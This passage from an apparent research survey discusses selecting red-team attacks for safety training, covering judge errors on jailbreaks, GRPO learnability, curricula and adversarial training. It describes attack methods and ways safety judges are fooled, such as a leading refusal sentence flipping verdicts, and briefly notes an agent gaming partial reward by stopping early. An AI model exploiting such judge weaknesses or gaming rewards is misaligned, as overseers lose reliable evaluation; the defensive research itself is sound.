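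*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) later adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, and *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) adapted it to training language models on general text. A developer could also apply it to red-team findings. Suppose the helper has trained only on findings that people have checked, and the developer compares the probability that each model gives the proposed response. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

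| Unchecked finding | Main model | Helper | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known trick that still works | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 |
| Attack the main model already resists | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Harmless reply that the judge called harmful | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Real attack using a new strategy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

Three of these findings look equally valuable when ranked by current loss alone. Reducible loss correctly gives the judge's error a low score, but it gives the new strategy the same low score because the helper's training data contained nothing like it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect rare groups, which affect the holdout loss less. This is a serious problem for red-teaming, since a rare weakness may be the finding the developer most needs. The score would work better for ranking examples of familiar strategies than for deciding which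 new strategies to discard.

### Adversarial images and wrong labels both score high

There is also evidence that attacks are unusually informative. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, measured how far a network's predictions move when one example leaves the training set. Up to a constant, their measure for example i is

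information(i) = average over x of ‖f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)‖²

where f is the network trained on everything and f₋ᵢ is the network trained without i. They estimated the difference with a simplified, linear version of the network, which saved them from retraining it for every example.

In one experiment, researchers replaced 10% of a set of 1,000 cat and dog pictures with adversarial versions, changed very slightly so that a network would misclassify them. The adversarial pictures were more informative on average than the normal ones. If the same is true of language models, training on a successful attack should usually change a model more than training on an ordinary example, as developers who train on successful attacks assume.

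However, mislabelled pictures also scored higher than correctly labelled ones, because a network has to memorise something peculiar to fit a wrong label, and this changes its predictions too. The measure squares the change, so it records the size but not whether the predictions got better. An example that makes predictions worse has negative training value but can still get a high score.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried discarding examples from a set of handwritten 4s and 9s. They could remove many of the least informative examples with little effect on accuracy. But once they had removed more than 80% of the set, a network trained on the remaining examples did worse than one trained on the same number of the least informative examples. The most informative examples included outliers, and a small set of them was a poor substitute for typical digits.

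### False successes in red-team data

A red-team finding can be effectively mislabeled when the judge makes a mistake, the rule is unclear, or the task is impossible. The harm depends on the response that the developer pairs with the finding. Teaching the model to refuse wastes an example if it had already refused a harmful request, and makes the model less useful if it had given a harmless answer.

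In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran one jailbreak method, GCG, against two older Llama models and used eight automatic evaluators to judge the same 1,040 replies. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found 48 real successes. The table is calculated from the errors they report for four evaluators.

| Evaluator | Successes reported | False successes | Share that were false | Real successes missed |
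|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 27 | 40% | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 20 | 31% | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 | 18% | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 45 | 78% | 35 |

All four would have given a training set a higher share of wrong examples than the 10% that ruined highest-loss selection on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose, because a developer would normally mix the attacks with other data, and another person might have labelled some replies differently.

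The errors were also concentrated in particular topics. Of the 34 Llama 3 replies that OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged, 32 were apparent refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 attacks that actually succeeded against Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 asked for misinformation. Training data selected by this classifier would contain little about misinformation, so missed successes can reduce the range of topics in the data as well as the number of examples.

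*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models and collected replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful and 5,205 (78%) to be harmless. The percentages here follow the paper's counts. The paper prints them the wrong way round, but it also describes harmless ratings as the most common. The labelling rule favoured the attacker, since even instructions that wouldn't work could count as harmful if the model was trying to comply.

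Four other judges then assessed a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than guessing. This result doesn't show how accurate judges are in general use, because every reply in the test had already convinced one judge, which excluded the easy refusals. But a red team's successes go through the same selection before they reach a training set.

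The harder an attack searches for replies that a judge rates as harmful, the more it selects for the judge's errors. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless replies will produce about ten false successes. Another method uses the judge's score to improve its attacks, which can lead it towards replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. Training an attacker on rewards from a judge carries the same risk. *ATTCK-R* (2026) notes a related problem in multi-turn attacks, where a judge's error partway through a conversation can change what the attacker tries next.

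Other recent measurements of judges' accuracy vary widely. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes among 596 replies labelled by people, but 16.5% of the successes it reported were false. Three general language models used as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes, and 6% to 19% of the successes they reported were false. Adding a one-sentence refusal before an otherwise harmful reply reversed their verdicts 39% to 88% of the time, so a red team relying on such a judge could lose the cases in which a model apologises and then complies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

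Some new judges agree closely with people. Two people each checked 100 verdicts for *RedDarwin* (2026) and agreed with its judge on 95 and 96, and the judge reported slightly more successes than either person did. For *SynChain* (2026), which attacked agents that operate computers, people agreed with the judge on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were false successes. But high agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the search for refusal phrases agreed with the human labels on 97% of replies, yet 40% of its reported successes were false. *SynChain*'s result is more convincing than its percentage alone would be, because its judge also scored 0.91 out of 1 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

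Better judges can't resolve ambiguous cases when the rule itself is unclear. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. In their experiment, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it as violent, while two others treated it as parody. OpenAI's trained attacker has also exploited ambiguous cases. If a developer trains on such cases before clarifying the rule, the model learns whichever reading the judge applied.

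A task that an agent can't finish even without an attack resembles the unlearnable picture questions. The agent will fail every try at the attacked version, so GRPO gets no training signal. Supervised fine-tuning may do worse, because a recorded run without the injection can itself be a failure, which the agent would learn to copy.

### Writing examples instead of picking them

The comparison with active learning has limits, because an active learner picks examples from an existing pool, while a red team writes its own. The score proposed by Houlsby and colleagues can in principle guide the writing of new examples, but in their experiments they chose examples from fixed pools, as did Karamcheti and colleagues and Bickford Smith and colleagues.

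A fixed pool contains a limited number of errors to select, but an attacker that has found a flaw in its judge can produce new examples that exploit it for as long as training continues. Noise may therefore be a bigger problem for automated red-teaming than the older experiments suggest. The attacker also searches a space of possible texts far larger than the pool of 100,000 on which BALD failed.

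Active learning also starts without knowing the label, while a red team has already seen what the model did, so different scores are useful. If an agent obeys an injection 99% of the time, its behaviour has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so uncertainty sampling would skip an obvious failure. Reducible loss is a closer match for red-teaming because it compares the model's behaviour with a known correct response.

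One advantage of writing examples is that a red-teamer who doubts a success can run it again, remove the suspicious part or write a variant to find out whether the failure is real. Checking only the reported successes also saves reading. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, a person could have removed all 27 false successes from the search for refusal phrases by reading 68 replies instead of 1,040, but would not have found the seven real successes that the search missed.

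## Difficulty, learnability and the order of training

Curriculum learning is a way to order a model's training examples, unlike active learning, which is used to select them. Training usually starts with easy examples and adds harder ones as the model improves. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues introduced the method in *Curriculum Learning* (2009) and reported that models learned faster this way than from examples in random order. If order matters for safety training too, an attack could be useless early in training but valuable later.

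Later experiments disagreed about whether order helps, and some favoured starting with the hardest examples. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out. They scored each picture's difficulty by how consistently models not trained on it classified it correctly. They tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, adding pictures easiest first, hardest first or in random order.

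With clean labels and ordinary training time, no ordering of the training examples helped. Many of the 180 schedules beat the average ordinary run, but some will do that by luck. The advantage disappeared in a comparison with the best of equally many ordinary runs.

Starting with easy pictures did help when the researchers cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, and when they scrambled at least 20% of the labels, while starting with hard ones helped in neither case. Both conditions could apply to red-team data, because safety fine-tuning is often short and automatic judging produces many false successes. However, when 20% or 60% of the labels were wrong, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled pictures, so a developer could get the same benefit by checking the labels.

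### Why an attack that always works can teach nothing

Difficulty matters more directly in reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares a group of the model's attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task containing a prompt injection and obeys the injection every time. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model has failed as badly as it can, and this attack does nothing to change it. Eight perfect attempts have the same effect, since every reward then equals a mean of 1.

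A single good attempt restores the signal. The mean becomes 1/8, the good attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38.

Let p be the chance that a single attempt earns the reward. For a chatbot facing a jailbreak, p is the chance that it resists. For an agent trained with the reward that He and colleagues used, p is the chance that it resists the injection and also finishes the user's task. A group of eight is mixed unless all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, so

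chance of a mixed group = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A developer could instead keep sampling until both outcomes appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/[p(1 − p)] − 1.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Expected attempts until both outcomes appear | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
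| 1% | 8% | 100 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 34% | 20 | 0.048 |
| 10% | 57% | 10 | 0.090 |
| 25% | 90% | 4.3 | 0.188 |
| 50% | 99% | 3 | 0.250 |

The table is symmetric, so an attack that the model resists 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it resists 1% of the time. Larger groups help but take more compute. With p at 1%, a group of 64 is mixed 47% of the time and takes eight times as much compute to generate as a group of 8.

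### The learnability score

The last column, p(1 − p), is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) call it learnability in *LILO*. They argue that, for several common algorithms and under simplifying assumptions, the expected improvement from one training step is at most proportional to p(1 − p). The model may learn less than this limit allows. For example, a question with a random answer could stay at p = 50%, where p(1 − p) is highest, however long the model trains.

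GRPO is an exception to their result. Because it divides by the standard deviation, the squared advantages in a mixed group of eight always add up to eight, whether one attempt succeeded or four did. So a low p hurts GRPO mainly by making mixed groups rare. Foster and colleagues note that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero worked better without this division.

To test the score, they had small language models attempt each question in a pool eight times, then trained them only on the questions with the highest learnability. The pool was usually four times as large as needed. On mathematics problems, the models matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. The speed-up in time is smaller because the models also have to attempt the questions that are discarded. In one setup, each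 step took 280 seconds instead of 220. The smallest reduction in steps, 1.5 times, came with GRPO. This is consistent with the effect of GRPO's division, but that test also used a different model and dataset.

### Filtering out the hopeless and the solved

Developers of reasoning models already select training problems by difficulty. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards every problem the model solved in all of its attempts or in none, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. The team added this filter after its other changes, and the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. That was the largest gain from any single change, though it may depend on the changes made earlier.

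Recent systems repeat the filtering as the model changes. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) kept questions that its starting model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, then filtered them again with partly trained versions of the model. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes removing the easiest problems between training stages, so that the minimum difficulty rises with the model's ability.

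Having some difficulty filter seems to matter more than its exact cut-offs. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained on tasks that the starting model passed 20% to 50% of the time. Removing the filter lowered the score on a benchmark of hard prompts by 6.8 points. Lowering the range to 10–30% gave the weakest overall results of the ranges tested, but it also left only 3,500 examples instead of about 8,000, so the harder examples may not have been the cause.

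Other results are less favourable to filtering. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a model trained with DAPO's filter peaked at around step 75 and then improved less than one trained without it, while each step took more compute. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) offers a possible reason. Once the filter removes groups with no right answers, every remaining wrong answer shares a group with a right one and so gets a penalty. With p at 1% and groups of eight, the average penalty for a wrong answer becomes about 15 times larger, while the average reward for a right answer hardly changes. The paper concludes that the model learns more to avoid the wrong answers it has seen than to repeat the rare right one. But rewards and penalties still cancel out within each group, so the size of the practical effect isn't obvious from the formula.

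Estimating p reliably also takes many attempts. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sorted 1,023 mathematics problems, labelling a problem hard if a small model solved it at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems labelled hard in either of two sortings were labelled hard in both. They estimated that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem. A rule from earlier work would have excluded 218 problems because the model had earned no reward on them during training, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts.

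A developer who tests each attack eight times would make the same mistake. An attack that the model resists 5% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding on all eight tries, which would make it seem impossible to resist. Setting aside the attacks that succeed every time and retesting them later makes more sense than deleting them.

### Getting a signal from an attack that always works

The zero-advantage argument applies to reinforcement learning that compares a model's own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning instead supplies the right response, and its updates are largest when the model gives that response a low probability, as happens with an attack that always works. By this measure alone, a developer using supervised fine-tuning should prefer the attacks with the highest success rates.

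The prompt-injection experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with this difference between the two methods. Across three attackers and two small models, agents trained by fine-tuning failed 28 of 240 attack tests, while agents trained by reinforcement learning on the same attacks failed 63 of 240. The fine-tuned agents failed less often in all six comparisons, though fine-tuning also reduced performance on ordinary tasks more, which may explain part of the advantage.

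By the same argument, overly strong attacks could have contributed to PISmith's poor result on Qwen3-4B, but attack strength alone doesn't explain it well. PISmith's data did worse than RL-Hammer's on that model only under reinforcement learning, as expected if many of PISmith's attacks were too strong to produce mixed groups. But PIPETTE-Red's attempts succeeded about as often as PISmith's during red-teaming, roughly 46% and 45% of the time, and its data produced a much more robust agent under reinforcement learning. A proper check would measure how often the starting model earned the reward on each stored attack.

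Changing the reward can also produce a signal. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score a chatbot's replies from 1 for a proper refusal to 5 for full compliance, and set the defender's reward at (5 − score)/4. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight score 5 and one scores 4. A pass-or-fail reward would treat all eight as failures. The graded reward gives the slightly less harmful reply 0.25 and the others 0. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that reply would get an advantage of +2.65, the same as a full refusal would have earned in its place.

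Partial credit needs care with agents. Suppose an agent resists an injection half the time but finishes the user's task in only 2% of those cases, so its chance of doing both, p, is 1%. Giving it half the reward for resisting would provide plenty to learn from, but it could earn that half by stopping whenever it saw something suspicious.

Developers can also raise p before or during reinforcement learning. He and colleagues began their complete defence by prompting the agent to write examples of checking outside text for attempts to redirect it, then fine-tuning it on those examples. If such a warm-up raised p from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight that are mixed would rise from 8% to 57%. Chakma and colleagues cite work on reasoning that similarly helps the model by giving it the first part of a solution, or extra information when its unaided attempts fail. A developer could temporarily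 tell an agent which passage is the injection, though the agent would eventually have to manage without being told.

### When the hardest examples help most

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the case for intermediate difficulty. They had each model attempt every training problem 5 or 10 times, then used GRPO to train it on a tenth of the problems, chosen in one of four ways. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on a task about tracking objects as people swap them.

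| Task and model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Mathematics, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swapped objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

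Training on the hardest problems gave the largest gains in every comparison, though for Phi-4 on mathematics the lead over random selection was only about one point. The advantage of hard problems appears to come from learnability. Pikus and colleagues measured the share of training steps in which a group of attempts included both successes and failures. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, this share was 34.1% with the hardest problems and 3.7% with the easiest, which the model soon solved every time. Across models and selection methods, the share of mixed steps accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66).

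The "hardest" problems were therefore not impossible, since the models could solve some of them some of the time. But Qwen3-4B still learned nothing from about two-thirds of the training steps on its best mathematics set. A red team's hardest attacks could be much further beyond a model's ability, because an automated attacker keeps searching for text that the model cannot resist, while people who write school mathematics tests want pupils to be able to answer them.

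The advantage of hard problems was also smaller for a weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B gained 40.3 points from the hardest tenth and 36.5 from the easiest. The researchers report that Qwen3-4B improved on a much harder mathematics competition only when trained on hard problems. But that test had 15 questions, so the improvement from 33.3% to 40% is one more correct answer.

Whether hard examples are worth keeping can also depend on the amount of data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that, when cutting down a training set, it was better to keep the hard examples if data were plentiful and the easy ones if data were scarce. A model with few examples first has to learn what a typical member of each class looks like, and easy examples teach it that. After that, more easy examples add little, while hard ones help it locate the exact boundary between classes.

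Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) found the same reversal in *Active Learning on a Budget*. Choosing typical examples worked better than choosing those the model was unsure about when there were very few labels, but worse when there were many. The poor results from small training sets of only ambiguous WinoGrande examples, or only the most informative handwritten digits, fit this pattern.

Whether data is scarce probably depends on how much the model already knows. That would explain an apparent exception to the pattern, the success of hard problems in the GRPO experiment, even though a tenth of the object-tracking problems is only about a dozen. Those language models had already learned a great deal before this training began, whereas a classifier trained from scratch learns everything from its labelled examples. For red-team data, this favours clear, typical attacks when a kind of attack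 is new to the model, and unusual ones once it handles the typical cases.

### Attacks that become useful later

Suppose a developer has three attacks, and each stage of training multiplies the defender's odds of resisting each one by 19. The table shows the chance that the defender resists each attack, and then the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed.

| Stage of training | Mild attack | Moderate attack | Strong attack |
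|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% (99%) | 5% (34%) | 0.3% (2%) |
| Middle | 95% (34%) | 50% (99%) | 5% (34%) |
| Late | 99.7% (2%) | 95% (34%) | 50% (99%) |

The strong attack has the highest success rate at every stage, but under GRPO it is almost useless early in training and the most useful of the three late in training. A developer who ranked the attacks by success rate at the start and kept only the top one would give the defender almost nothing to learn from. The example assumes that training on one attack improves resistance to the others. If each attack exploits an unrelated weakness, practice on the mild one won't help the defender resist the strong one, and the developer will need a hint, a warm-up or fine-tuning.

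With fine-tuning, the strong attack is the better choice throughout in the same table. The prediction that the best attack changes during training therefore depends on the training method as well as the defender. Real training also changes which attacks succeed most often, because it fixes some weaknesses before others. Yun and colleagues use this effect by retraining the victim model, which pushes their attacker from easy attacks towards harder ones.

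Several safety studies that select or update attacks bear on this prediction. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares a defender trained against an attacker that kept learning with one trained against a static attacker. The defender trained against the learning attacker was 17.33% more robust and also did better on a test of general helpfulness. This supports keeping the attacks up to date, but the benefit may have come from covering more kinds of attack. The learning attacker's prompts were more varied than those of an attacker trained alone, which kept returning to disinformation campaigns.

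Wang and colleagues train a single model as both attacker and defender, and store the attacks that it handles badly. The program chooses which to replay by

priority = (1 − r) + c √[ln N / (n + 1)]

where r is the defender's latest reward on the attack, n is the number of times the program has replayed it, N is the number of stored attacks, and c sets how much to favour attacks with few replays. After each replay, the program updates r using the current model and deletes the attack if the model now handles it well. The ranking therefore never gets far out of date.

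This rule favours hard attacks, however. An attack that always draws the worst possible reply scores 1, the maximum, on the first term, but its learnability would be 0. The graded reward may explain how the defender can still learn from such attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rates of six jailbreak methods fell from 38.6–94.5% to 1.3–3.0%. The closest competing defence in the comparison left them at 2.5–5.2%, but it differs in much more than how it selects attacks.

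In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a fixed order from easy to hard. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a safe response more likely and an unsafe one less likely, relative to a reference copy of the model. They counted an example as easy if the untrained model's reply was closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They trained the model in three stages of increasing difficulty and added the harder examples gradually within each stage.

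This lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks by 16.5 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO on the same data, across three models with three training runs each. It also matched ordinary DPO's safety with 75% of the data. But the method replaces the reference copy after each stage, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of order alone. The gain also can't come from avoiding groups with equal rewards, because DPO supplies both responses. Finally, the test compares difficulty among ordinary safety examples, most of which didn't come from an attacker searching for failures.

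These comparisons all change something besides difficulty. A direct test would take attacks that use the same strategies, group them by how often the current defender resists them, and train identical copies of the defender on equal numbers of attacks, with one group per copy. Repeating the test with a partly trained defender would show whether the best group for training shifts towards stronger attacks as the defender improves. Running it with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would show whether the two methods need different attacks.

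## Training on the strongest attacks

Research on image classifiers comes closer to such a test, because a researcher can make an attack stronger without changing what the picture shows or its label. The attacker makes small changes to the picture, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. In most of these experiments on CIFAR-10, each colour value could change by at most 8/255 of its full range. An attack gets stronger when it has more steps to search for a damaging change within that limit.

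### The case for strength

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard argument for training on the strongest attack available. They defined the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss, E is the average over pictures, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches S for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the network to lower that loss. If the loss is low even for the worst change in S, no allowed attack can fool the network. Training on a weaker attack doesn't guarantee this, because S may contain worse changes that the attack never finds.

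Danskin's theorem, a result from mathematical optimisation, also supports training on the worst change, because it implies that the gradient there gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and no practical attack is certain to find the worst change, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss under attack fall steadily during training.

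They compared two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method moves each colour value by the full limit ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each and bringing the picture back within the limit if a step takes it outside. When the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture, the final losses were nearly identical. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better.

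"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD, a multi-step attack, classified 87.3% of pictures correctly with no attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the PGD-trained network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack, while an ordinary network fell to 6.4% under FGSM, a weaker one-step attack. Networks trained on FGSM with large allowed changes had no resistance to PGD.

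Training on the strong attack also needed a large enough network. The smallest networks could learn the task from unaltered pictures, but when trained on attacked pictures they learned to give every picture the same label. An attack can therefore be too strong for a model to learn from even when training supplies the correct label and so avoids GRPO's problem of groups with equal rewards.

### How training on a weak attack can fail

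Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revisited one-step training in *Fast is better than free* and found that small changes to the attack decided whether the training worked. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | No attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
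| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The networks that scored zero had suffered what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses, even on the training pictures. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to gradient masking, in which the network changes so that its gradient no longer points towards damaging changes. FGSM then fails because it relies on that gradient for its only step, but the damaging changes still exist and a stronger attack finds them. A developer who tested the network only with FGSM would think it was well defended.

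Wong and colleagues also suspected that the training examples were too uniform. A single step from the original picture moves each colour value by the full limit or not at all, so the examples contain no intermediate changes. A 16/255 step from a random start has a similar effect, because it pushes the result to the edge of the allowed range. They concluded that training attacks need to span the whole range of allowed changes but don't need to be strong. This agrees with the evidence on coverage from language models, and here the researchers could vary the range of the attacks while keeping almost everything else the same.

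Training on the stronger attack, seven-step PGD, still gave 4.6 points more robust accuracy than the best one-step version, but it took 69 minutes instead of 12. On MNIST the difference disappeared. With small networks and a reduced limit on changes, the researchers could prove that 96.8% of digits were safe from every allowed attack after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training remains delicate, and *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

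### Strong attacks and hard inputs

"Training on harder attacks" can mean searching longer for a damaging change to the same input, or choosing inputs on which the model is easier to fool. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities to the correct label "cat":

| | One-step attack | Twenty-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The strong attack on the clear photograph and the weak attack on the blurred one produce the same loss. But a classifier can learn to resist the strong attack by relying on features of the cat that the attacker can't easily change, and the blurred photograph may have few such features.

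A red team's success rate likewise depends on both attack strength and input difficulty. An attacker can break more tasks by making better attacks or by facing tasks on which the model was already close to failing. The min-max formula supports using stronger attacks on each input, but not favoring hard inputs, because it averages over all inputs equally.

### Raising the strength gradually

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found that strong attacks could do harm early in training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 120 passes through the data, replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20. The finished network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. They then designed a schedule that stops each attack at a set strength and raises that strength as training continues. To measure strength, they calculated

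c(x′) = ε‖∇L‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇L

where x′ is the attacked picture and the gradient is taken there. The first term is the most that any allowed change could raise the loss if the gradient stayed constant, and the second is how much of that the attack has already used. A value of 0 means that the attack has no obvious way to improve.

Early attacks may also matter less because they soon stop working on the network. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) tested a finished network on attacks made against its earlier versions, and concluded that attacks from the first part of training contributed little to its final robustness.

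Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, reported a much larger benefit from starting with weak attacks. They trained first on unaltered pictures, then on one-step PGD attacks, and added a step whenever accuracy on validation pictures had not improved for ten passes through the training data. The full method raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of pictures classified correctly under every test attack, from 46.18% to 69.27%.

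That gain depended on combining the curriculum with two other changes: mixing weaker attacks into each batch and rounding colour values to 16 levels before classifying a picture. The researchers tested these parts separately on the same network.

| Method | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.18% |
| Ordinary training and rounding | 47.04% |
| Mixing and rounding, without the curriculum | 35.33% |
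| Curriculum | 41.40% |
| Curriculum and mixing | 1.20% |
| Curriculum and rounding | 61.25% |
| Curriculum, mixing and rounding | 69.27% |

The curriculum alone made the network less robust, but adding it to the rest of the method raised the score by 34 points. Rounding was also essential, and may have helped partly by making the gradient less useful to the test attacks. In a later test on a different network, curriculum training scored only 46.06% under 20-step PGD, almost the same as Mądry and colleagues' method.

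Cai and colleagues provide better evidence of what happens when training moves on to stronger attacks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one network reached almost 100% accuracy against six-step PGD after training on the seven-step version. After two more lessons with stronger attacks, its accuracy against the same six-step attack had fallen below 10%. Resistance to a stronger attack therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to a weaker one, even when the attacks differ only in their number of steps. Mixing in earlier attacks reduced this forgetting, but the network remained vulnerable to attacks stronger than any in its training. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) similarly mixes original training examples with selected adversarial ones so that the model doesn't lose its ordinary skills.

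### Stopping once the attack works

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, adjusted the strength separately for each picture. Their "friendly adversarial training" uses the least damaging change that still fools the network by a small margin ρ. In place of the inner maximum, it solves

minimise L(x′, y) subject to L(x′, y) − min over labels k of L(x′, k) ≥ ρ

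The program runs PGD and stops it between zero and three steps after the network's first mistake. If the network never makes a mistake, training uses the result of the full attack. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attacks get stronger without a fixed schedule.

The method stops the attack early because a long attack can make the network represent a cat almost exactly as it represents dogs. Training must then separate thoroughly mixed examples, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. The researchers compared their results with figures that Wang, Ma and colleagues had published for the other methods.

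| Training method | No attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Cai and colleagues | 77.43% | 46.06% |
| Wang and colleagues | 85.03% | 48.70% |
| Friendly, limit of 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Friendly, limit of 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, stopping the attack early raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by two points and barely changed robustness. Continuing an attack after it had succeeded therefore seems to have added little training value. Robustness rose by four points only when Zhang and colleagues also doubled the size of the changes allowed in training. Standard training on the worst changes fails at about that size, so gentler attacks let the network train on a wider range of changes.

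The advantage over TRADES was smaller. TRADES balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against stable predictions under attack, and its best friendly version scored 57.12% under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.61% for the original. These results also don't support training on failed attacks, because the friendly method uses a successful attack whenever it finds one.

### Training for too long

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the length of training could matter more than these changes to the attack. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured the test error under ten-step PGD throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. On ImageNet, a much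 larger collection of photographs, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

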